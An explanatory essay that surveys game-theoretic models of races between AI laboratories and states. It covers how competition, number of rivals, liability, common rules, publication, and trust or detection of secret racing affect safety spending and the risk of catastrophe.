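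How far precautions set a team back depends partly on the technology. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k points instead of one, the formula becomes s = μ/(ken), so halving the delay from precautions has the same effect as halving enmity. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the team with the lower score can still win, but its chance shrinks as the race becomes more "decisive". At a decisiveness of 10, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins 73% of the time, and at a decisiveness of 1 it wins 52% of the time. Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting safety adds less to a team's chance of winning, and they also make public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge. If decisiveness grows without limit, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

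Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to get one. The example is suggestive but not conclusive, because the United States had also entered the war in the meantime and would have hurried anyway.

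In the basic model, a winner that causes a disaster loses its whole prize, which makes the model less pessimistic than if the winner kept some of it. If a court also makes the winner pay damages of L times the prize, then with μ = 1 and e = 1 the equilibrium becomes s = 1/n + L/(1 + L), up to a maximum of 1. Two teams choose total safety if the damages equal the prize, but five teams do so only if the damages are four times the prize. Safety falls if the winner collects part of the prize before the disaster. For example, if its owners have already sold their shares and so keep a third of the prize, two teams take no precautions at all.

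Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more. If both teams' safety counts equally, each gets only half the benefit of its own care. In the two-team race with μ = 1 and enmity 1, this lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.25.

Whether a catastrophe that hits everyone deters a race depends on the model. In the basic model, making the disaster worse for all the teams deters them from racing, because losing to a rival becomes less bad by comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result for competitors deciding when to deploy AGI. The winner and loser suffer the catastrophe alike, so it cancels out when competitors compare moving first with moving second, and they race however large it is.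 The difference seems to depend on whether holding back makes the disaster less likely. Holding back achieves little if a rival would soon deploy an equally dangerous system. But if a laboratory can win with a safer system than its rival would have built, it has a reason to take care, even if the catastrophe would hit both.

Safety work can also take time without putting a team behind, if whoever awards the prize gives credit for it. Suppose customers add r points to a team's score for each unit of safety, so that each unit lowers the score by only 1 − r points. Two teams with enmity 1 choose total safety once r reaches 0.5, and five teams once it reaches 0.8. If r is above 1, safety helps a team win. Precautions that slow teams less would have the same effect, but this remedy needs customers who can recognise a safe product, not just better engineering.

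Finally, the basic race happens only once, so a team that loses cannot try again. If a loser can later build a successful system and earn a prize half as large, the difference between winning and losing is halved. Companies may also compete in a perpetual race, trying to stay ahead of each other with no finish. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, argues that these companies still have an incentive to hurry if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, especially when the gap between them is small. The pressure to hurry depends more on how long a company that loses the lead stays behind than on whether the race has a finish.

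*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that a state that has fallen behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if its rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable itself.

### A near finish and a distant one

The basic model does not represent time, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. In each round, two developers share an income from their existing AI products. Whichever completes the last step first wins a much larger prize. Safe developers pay for their precautions and advance one step per round. Unsafe developers skip this expense and advance faster, by 1.5 steps per round in the main example, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. An inspector may also catch them, and they then earn nothing for that round.

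Han and colleagues calculate which behaviour spreads in a population of 100 virtual developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than assuming that developers reason their way to an equilibrium. A developer acts safely in every round, acts unsafely in every round, or acts safely in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

When the finish is near, with a prize of 10,000 after 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step. Existing products bring in only 4 per round, so earnings depend almost entirely on the prize. If both developers are unsafe, they reach the end 1.5 times as fast but keep their winnings only if they avoid a setback. Their average earnings per round are higher than if both were safe when the probability of a setback, p, is below 33%, because 1.5 × (1 − p) is then more than 1.

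Unsafe behaviour spreads well beyond that point. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer takes half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. Across the two cases, the unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes and the safe developer wins half a prize, a ratio of 3 before counting speed and setbacks. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if 3 × 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which requires p to be above 78%.

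| Chance of a setback | What spreads | What earns the developers most | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers their earnings |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Raises their earnings |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little |

With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can win the prize from all the others. Neither threshold depends on how likely the inspector is to catch an unsafe developer, because losing an income of 4 matters little to a developer racing for a prize of 10,000. A regulator would therefore have to limit the speed of development or put the prize at risk.

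When the finish is a million steps away, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the ordinary income matters far more. Copying the rival's last move now works well, because a developer that turns unsafe gains an advantage for only one round, then faces an equally unsafe rival for the rest of the race. Precautions cost 1 per round, half of each developer's share of the income. Without inspections, two unsafe developers therefore earn more than two safe ones as long as the chance of a setback is below 50%. But copying does better than constant unsafe behaviour once that chance is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the developers may end up more careful than is good for their own earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that range.

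This conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues add up the developers' earnings and leave out the public. When the finish is near, the only advantage of everyone being unsafe is that the same prize arrives after about 67 rounds instead of 100. If each setback harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, two safe developers would be better for society whenever the chance of a setback was above 17%, rather than 33%. Overregulation may be a real danger where accidents harm only the company that causes them, but that argument is much weaker where they also harm others.

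Han and colleagues tested a version in which an unsafe developer's setback also takes away its safe rival's earnings. This change makes almost no difference when the finish is near, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize. In a long race it encourages recklessness, because a developer gains less from being careful if a rival's setback can wipe out its earnings.

A regulator would need to know which kind of race it faced, and there may be many. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* refers to "hundreds of 'AI races'", some to produce marketing software and others to combine AI with military hardware. The volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* played a version of Han and colleagues' race.

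### What the basic model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues allow a loser to benefit from a rival's success, but they do not consider how competitors might divide the prize. Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause, a commitment by companies to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. If the winner of the two-team race with μ = 1 and enmity 1 must give away half the prize, and the competitors value the donation as much as their own profits, enmity falls to 0.5 and the 50% risk disappears. If they value the donation half as much, enmity falls to two thirds and the risk to 25%. But a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt any attempt to make it pay, and competitors who expect that would keep racing for the whole prize.

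The model also has no customers, so a careless team has no reputation to lose. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers penalize carelessness enough to prevent this. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and waiting for it to fail is a poor test if the failure may be irreversible. The people harmed may also not be the customers, as when a court buys a biased tool for deciding which defendants should stay in jail before trial.

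The model also fixes the number of teams from the start. In reality, a company that enters later can copy some of the leader's research, learn from the leader's mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues accept that these advantages may outweigh those of being first, in which case nobody has much reason to rush. But if the newcomer competes for the same winner-takes-all prize, it adds a team to the race. In the model, going from two teams to three lowers the equilibrium safety level from 0.5 to 0.33 when μ = 1 and enmity is 1.

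The teams also cannot revise their choice during the race, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* goes beyond the basic model in another way, by estimating the size of each reason for speed.

The model has no common safety rule, but one can be added. Suppose a regulator requires both teams in the two-team race to choose a safety level of at least 0.8. Each would prefer a lower level, so both choose exactly 0.8. Each team wins as often as before, but the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. This raises each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.4, so both should welcome the rule.

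The regulator would also need to be able to measure s. In the model, every team knows exactly how safe its own system is, but Askell and colleagues thought that even the companies building AI had very limited means of estimating the harm it might do. A company that overrates its precautions will take too little care even without a rival, and a regulator with no better information may set the minimum too low or too high.

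## How much of a laboratory's speed comes from rivalry

Since nobody can observe OpenAI without competitors, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University built a model of the industry and took the competition out. The paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates three reasons for a laboratory to hurry:

- Impatience, which economists call discounting: money next year is worth less to the laboratory than money today.
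- The *hazard externality*: part of the catastrophe risk from its speed falls on other laboratories, so it does not count that part.
- The contest: a laboratory that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

Only the contest is racing pressure in the strict sense, because only there does care cost a laboratory ground.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The main version has three laboratories, each of which chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making its AI systems more capable. Each also spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, which means spending 50% on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates as the AI systems help with the research, so the second half of the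 progress takes about the last three months.

Gan defines a catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, and a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three. Some of the danger comes from using a capable model and grows with every month of use. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Slowing down therefore lowers the danger by letting the laboratories learn more about safety before they reach each level, but raises it by keeping them at each level longer.

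### The value of a month

Gan measures danger by *cumulative hazard*, the monthly risks added together. A risk of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The *value of a month*, V, is how much cumulative hazard falls if all the laboratories take a month longer. If V is 8%, the extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.08, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.08.

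V would be negative if safety research taught nobody anything, because delay would only prolong the danger. Nobody in the model would then have a reason to slow down. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about real laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those risks.

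Suppose that N laboratories are working at the same speed and one of them considers finishing a month later. With Gan's numbers, it would reason as follows:

1. Its own work becomes safer. Since it produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, the industry's hazard falls by V/N. The other laboratories benefit just as much, but it does not count their benefit.
2. It gets its money a month later. This costs it the monthly discount rate, r, which is 0.25%.
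3. It is less likely to win the prize. With three laboratories, its chance falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, a loss of about 5% of what it had. The prize makes up half of what it expects to earn, so this costs it about 2.5%. In symbols the cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ (kappa) measures how far the prize depends on arriving early.

The laboratory accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

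V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, made up of 0.25% for impatience, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest. In the main version, the value of a month of delay rises with the laboratories' speed, so they speed up until that value reaches the hurdle.

Under a common rule, all three laboratories take the extra month together. Their chances of winning don't change and each gets the full safety benefit, so the month is worth taking if that benefit exceeds r, or 0.25%. Suppose the benefit is 6%. A laboratory acting alone would gain 2% in safety and lose 2.75%, so it would refuse. If all three waited, each would gain 6% and lose 0.25%.

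### Taking out one reason at a time

| Scenario | Hurdle, a month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
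| Common rule, delay of at most a year | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. The research can still be completed in under six years because compute in the model doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Gan takes this growth as given, but investors might not pay for so many chips if the industry did almost no research. The rule that allows a one-year delay seems more realistic, and it leaves a risk of 47%.

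A common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest alone lowers it to 12%, which is 63 of those points, or 91%. But the share depends on which change comes first. If each laboratory first starts counting the harm that its speed does to the others, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the last 27 points, or 39%. The average over the two orders is about 65%.

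The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other. The private gain from the contest is 2.5% a month, and it becomes 7.5% in the hurdle only because each laboratory counts a third of the hazard. So it would be misleading to say that rivalry for the prize causes 91% of the danger, since fixing either problem alone would remove more than half of it.

The contest matters less when the risk is lower. Gan repeats the calculation for a full-speed risk of 25%, which a common rule would reduce to 3.8%. The racing hurdle is then 1.7% a month instead of 8.3%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is taken first, 20% if it is taken second and 44% on average, so the hazard externality is now the larger part.

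### How much a head start is worth

Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is 0, the prize is awarded at random, regardless of arrival dates. If κ is very high, the first to arrive almost always wins. With Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

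At this value, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 would lower a laboratory's chance of winning only slightly, from 33.3% to about 32.5%. The laboratory may still refuse to pause, because its own safety benefit from two weeks is also small. The race is sensitive to κ. Halving it cuts the research share to 8% and the risk to 49%, while doubling it raises the research share to 95%, the most that the 5% for safety allows, and the risk to 81%.

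κ puts a number on two of the five conditions for racing pressure: that the reward depends on being ahead, and that falling behind cannot be made good. Gan applies it to a single commercial prize. Applying it to the four competitions goes beyond the paper, and the values suggested here are rough judgements.

For the capability competition, κ could have almost any value. Lawfare published an argument that it is low because rivals quickly copy AI research and AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with whichever company came first. The argument for a high value is that a laboratory whose AI improves itself may pull further ahead every month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this self-improvement. If a lead of three months meant odds of ten to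 one, κ would be about 0.77, ten times Gan's value. The pressure to race depends on which value the laboratories believe is right.

κ is probably low in the adoption competition. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. A company that arrives late with a better product can therefore win them over. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly on models that compared less well with OpenAI's, which suggests that customers notice who is ahead and that any lead can be lost. κ would rise if Anthropic moved customers to the discounted multi-year contracts it now offers. For countries spreading AI through their own economies, κ should be near zero,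 since a hospital that starts using AI a year late can still use it.

Investors like signs of a lead, but they also get repeated chances to back a company that has fallen behind. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it could delay a model by a month without running out of money. This suggests a fairly low κ for the investment competition, at least for companies that have already raised a lot. A region that wants a data centre has no stake in which month a model comes out.

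The compute competition may reward early action strongly, because chips are scarce and companies order them years ahead. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a company whose success depends on getting enough compute. But κ here would measure the advantage of ordering early, and skipping a safety test does not get a laboratory its chips sooner. Large orders encourage haste for a different reason. Kahn explains that Anthropic owes much of the money however little its customers use, and according to the prospectus, revenue must grow rapidly to cover it. A delay in revenue would therefore hurt even a company with no rivals, so this pressure belongs under impatience in Gan's model, not under the contest.

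### More laboratories

If the prize stays at three times what a losing laboratory is worth, and each laboratory keeps its own compute as others join, Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two laboratories to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The research share rises from 11% to 50% and then to the maximum of 95%, and the risk rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and let each firm divide its share between speed and safety. They too find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. They also identify a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda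 explained that firms do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. When there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk. Limiting access to compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

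In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In that model, competitors are most reckless when there are two of them, and they become less reckless as more join. The risk depends only on the least careful competitor, so adding careful ones does not increase it. And in a large field, a competitor that gets slightly ahead of the others is still unlikely to win.

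In fact, Polborn and Gan have the same formula for what a competitor gains by edging ahead. It is proportional to

(N − 1)/N × P/(P + N)

where P is the prize divided by what a catastrophe would cost a loser. If P is below 1, this is highest with two competitors. In Gan's main version P is 3, so it is highest with three. A fourth laboratory still speeds up Gan's race because Gan keeps the industry's total hazard constant as laboratories join, so that each one's own speed endangers it less. If each laboratory carries a fixed hazard instead, its research share can fall as rivals join. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five laboratories, because more of them could cause a catastrophe.

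The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how much rivalry speeds up a laboratory. A merger of two laboratories might slow the race, but it would help most where the prize is large compared with what a catastrophe would destroy. Polborn also proves that if a small advantage is decisive enough, competitors abandon all restraint however small the prize, so merging five laboratories into two would not restore any.

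### Restraint, publication and safety spending

If one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06% of compute on its own, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of the improvement comes from the first laboratory's own change, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals did not react.

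Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about rivals. They find that if a firm can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the prize. With three laboratories, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a loser is worth, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main version is exactly at the threshold, so a small act of restraint doesn't change the rivals' speed.

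A voluntary promise by all three would not hold either, because each could gain by breaking it. This fits Anthropic's public position. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down by itself, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits in law. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that firms may support such rules out of self-interest, because common limits relieve the pressure on them all. A company that did not want to slow down could also safely promise to slow down if everyone else did.

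Amodei believes one company can do more than Gan's figures suggest. In what he calls a "race to the top", other laboratories copy good safety practices because those practices attract staff and sometimes customers. Gan's model leaves out recruitment, so its results cannot rule this out. Amodei's evidence comes mainly from his own experience of recruiting, and it concerns safety practices. It is much less clear whether a laboratory would also attract recruits by releasing its models later.

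If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about capability, both the contest and the hazard externality would disappear. No laboratory could get ahead, because each discovery would move all of them forward together. Since they would share one frontier, each laboratory's research would change the dates and the dangers for all of them in the same proportion. Each laboratory would then weigh the same costs and benefits as the whole industry, and Gan proves that research would slow to the common-rule pace.

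Publication would do less to reduce racing in practice than in Gan's model. A laboratory that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and one that keeps its best ideas secret can still use them to get ahead. Gan also leaves out that foreign rivals can read the findings. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the calculation omits the risk that criminals might use what the laboratories publish. The result explains why secrecy intensifies a race, but it isn't a strong argument for publishing everything.

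More safety spending reduces risk less when laboratories are free to choose their speed. In Gan's model, when the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, laboratories raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%. Faster racing also cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement from making safety research more productive. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

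AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that would cover both. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, a common limit of 5% on capability research lowers the risk to 40% even if safety spending stays at 5%. The risk would be lower still if safety spending rose to 25%.

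### How much the assumptions decide

The racing speed and the risk are inputs to Gan's model, not findings. The 18-month period, the 75% risk and the three companies come from AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. Gan added the assumption that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the value of κ that produces this split. As Gan acknowledges, the model therefore attributes to the contest any speed that impatience and the hazard externality cannot explain.

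If Gan has underestimated impatience, Gan has also overestimated the contest's effect. The discount rate of 0.25% a month is about 3% a year. If the owners of a laboratory want a return of 30% a year, as investors in a risky young company might, the discount rate is 2.5% a month. Impatience and the hazard externality then account for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, leaving less than 1 point for the contest.

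Managers who think the danger is small would hurry even without a prize. At a full-speed risk of 10%, a month of delay is worth only 0.63% at the assumed racing speed, which is below the 0.75% hurdle from impatience and the hazard externality. Below a risk of about 12%, the model can explain why laboratories use half of their compute for capability research without any contest between them. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not cover a rapid takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous, but a laboratory's decisions depend on how large its managers believe the risk is, and some may believe it is low.

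The fitted κ is also a poor measure of the market. It is 0.075 at a risk of 75%, but only about 0.01 at a risk of 25%, where the contest has to supply only about 1% a month. At the lower κ, a year's head start would improve a laboratory's odds by only about 12%. The value of a head start to customers surely does not depend this much on the danger of losing control, so evidence on what leads are worth would test the model better than more variations of its inputs.

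Changing the assumed research share has a much smaller effect. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. Research therefore took about four fifths of the total, although some of it was presumably safety research. When Gan assumes a racing share of 75% instead of 50%, κ rises only to 0.082, and removing the contest first still closes 92% of the gap.

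Leaving out revenue from customers is a bigger problem. The laboratories in Gan's model care only about what they are worth at the end of the takeoff period, so they gain nothing from using compute to serve customers. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in those six months. A real laboratory that slowed down could move chips from research to customers, and the revenue would offset some of the cost of waiting. But if customers leave for whichever company has the best model that month, slowing down also loses revenue straight away, which strengthens the contest. Under a common rule no laboratory falls behind, so laboratories could earn the extra revenue without losing customers to a better model. Including revenue would probably make a common rule more attractive to the laboratories, but it could make a laboratory acting alone either more or less willing to slow down.

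## Models in which rivals watch each other and can hold back

The laboratories in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it throughout the takeoff period. Real companies and governments can see some of what their rivals are doing and change course. If one competitor's restraint leads the others to hold back too, that competitor loses much less ground, and even a close capability competition may create little pressure to race.

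*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from the World Economic Forum that January. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Taken literally, this answer does not fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who knows that its rival will hold back does best by hurrying. It fits a game in which each player prefers to hold back if its rival does. Dario Amodei's answer, "I would prefer that", fits both games, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual rush.

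### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

In the earlier example of laboratories A and B, each one that hurried added 3 to the expected accident cost for both. Suppose instead that the first to hurry adds 5, because it takes the industry into dangerous territory, and the second adds only 1. Each laboratory's business is still worth 6, and the contract is still worth 8.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
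|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 1, 9 |
| **A hurries** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

Each side now does better by being careful if the other is careful, and by hurrying if the other hurries. This is called a *trust dilemma*. Both being careful is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hurrying. A should be careful only if it is at least 75% sure that B will be, because at 75% either choice brings an average of 7.75.

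Racing pressure in a trust dilemma therefore comes from doubt about the rival. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement to be careful if the other keeps it, so it may be enough for each to show the other that it is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, such an agreement needs penalties, because each side gains by cheating.

### Two states and a 15% risk

Which of the two kinds of dilemma two states are in depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each state decides once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper derives from surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing causes none. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is one, both states lose C, which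 can be greater than 1.

Take two evenly matched states, with W = 1 and fairly little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1 in the model's notation). If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, its odds rise by a factor of e^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, and it wins 82% of the time. A state can then expect:

- 0.5 if both pause
- 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) if it races alone
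- 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C if it pauses alone
- 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C if both race

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

A mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6, because racing alone then brings no more than 0.5. Once C reaches about 8.9, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. Between those values the two states are in a trust dilemma, where each does better to pause only if the other does. Since a safe loss is worth 0, a C of 1.6 means that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A government that considers extinction only slightly worse than foreign domination would race, but one that considers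 it several times worse would pause if it trusted its rival.

When one state is well ahead, the laggard is the one that has to be persuaded to pause. If the lead is 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's speed, then once C reaches about 1.4 the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because its best chance to catch up is while the leader is paused.

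The "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. If both states pause, one of them still wins, and the 0.5 in the table is each state's chance of winning. A ban under which nobody wins could be worth more or less than 0.5 to a state. The states also choose only once, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

### Firms that can see each other stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competing firms can respond to each other. Both advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing the frontier, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Early on, this risk is small and a firm carries on whatever its rival does. Later, each firm prefers to stop if the other stops too.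 The race can thus begin as ordinary competition and become a trust dilemma as the danger grows.

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they get out of this dilemma by reasoning backwards:

1. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm whose rival has stopped would stop at once, because the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit.
2. Its rival knows this, so it can stop first and count on the other to follow.
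3. Neither firm therefore goes beyond that level.

In this model, observation limits the pressure to race but does not remove it. In one of the paper's examples, a step forward raises a firm's profit by 30% through better technology and, when the firms are level, by another 50% through a larger market share. Two firms whose shares did not depend on their technology would stop when the hazard reached 0.3 per step, while two firms competing for share may continue until it reaches 0.8.

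A firm may also be slow to notice that its rival has stopped. In a second example, the hazard is constant and a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. An endless race can then be an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 units on average to notice a stop. At that threshold, a firm has a one in sixteen chance of noticing its rival's stop before the disaster. Stopping is worthwhile even at those odds because, in this example, a safe future in which both have stopped is worth 8.5 times as much as racing on.

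Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, and news takes an average of two units of time to arrive. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is sane below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. From 9% to 17%, sane firms may stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, endless racing becomes steadily less likely. At 50%, two sane firms race forever at most 4% of the time. These thresholds are low, which is encouraging, but they depend on the same large reward for surviving.

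Faster news can even do harm when trust is low. If a firm can quickly check whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep going until it has checked, and if both firms do this, neither stops. If the chance that a rival is sane is 8%, cutting the average delay in news below 2.3 units prevents the firms from stopping together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

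In this model, the danger ends when the firms stop. If a system they had already built remained dangerous, stopping would protect them less. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms would then respond to how fast the risk was growing rather than how high it was. A severe but steady risk would not make them stop, and a higher risk could prolong the race, because firms that are likely to be ruined anyway have less to protect.

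### Slowing down, and racing in secret

Few real pauses are permanent, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, the two firms can change speed whenever they like. Disaster cannot happen while both firms' capability stays within what safety research can handle, and the risk grows as the leader moves beyond that limit. *Pacing* means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

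Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a rate of 1. Racing adds half a unit of capability per unit of time compared with pacing. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow faster by ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If one firm alone slows down, its own growth falls by ½ × 2 = 1. The outcome depends on how these two numbers compare with the hazard of racing, which the paper expresses as an equivalent constant rate:

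| Hazard of racing | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both firms pace, or both race |
| Above 1 | Pacing; perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium |

When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms do better by racing, so they face no dilemma, although the public might not do better. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms need to trust each other. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level get 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing together and 0.345 by racing together. A leader with a small head start also gets 0.345 by racing at once. If it slows down until its rival catches up, it gets 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Testing the rival's intentions therefore lowers the leader's payoff by only about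 1.5% if the rival keeps racing, and raises it by about 7% if the rival paces too.

Two firms can keep each other pacing if each will race forever once it sees the other race. But AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may notice late. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can race in secret and build a lead of L/2, which its rival can never close if both then race at top speed. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the paper's discount rate of 3, a firm gains by cheating if L is more than about 0.61, a little over half the average time before a race would end in disaster. At a hazard of 0.6, it gains if L is more than about 0.09. So the less dangerous a race is, the faster firms must be able to detect cheating. At a hazard of 1 or more, firms can keep pacing however long detection takes.

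This gives firms a selfish reason to let outsiders inspect their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models, inside the companies. OpenAI's four outside assessors could serve this purpose only if Anthropic or Google learned quickly from them whether OpenAI was speeding up.

### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

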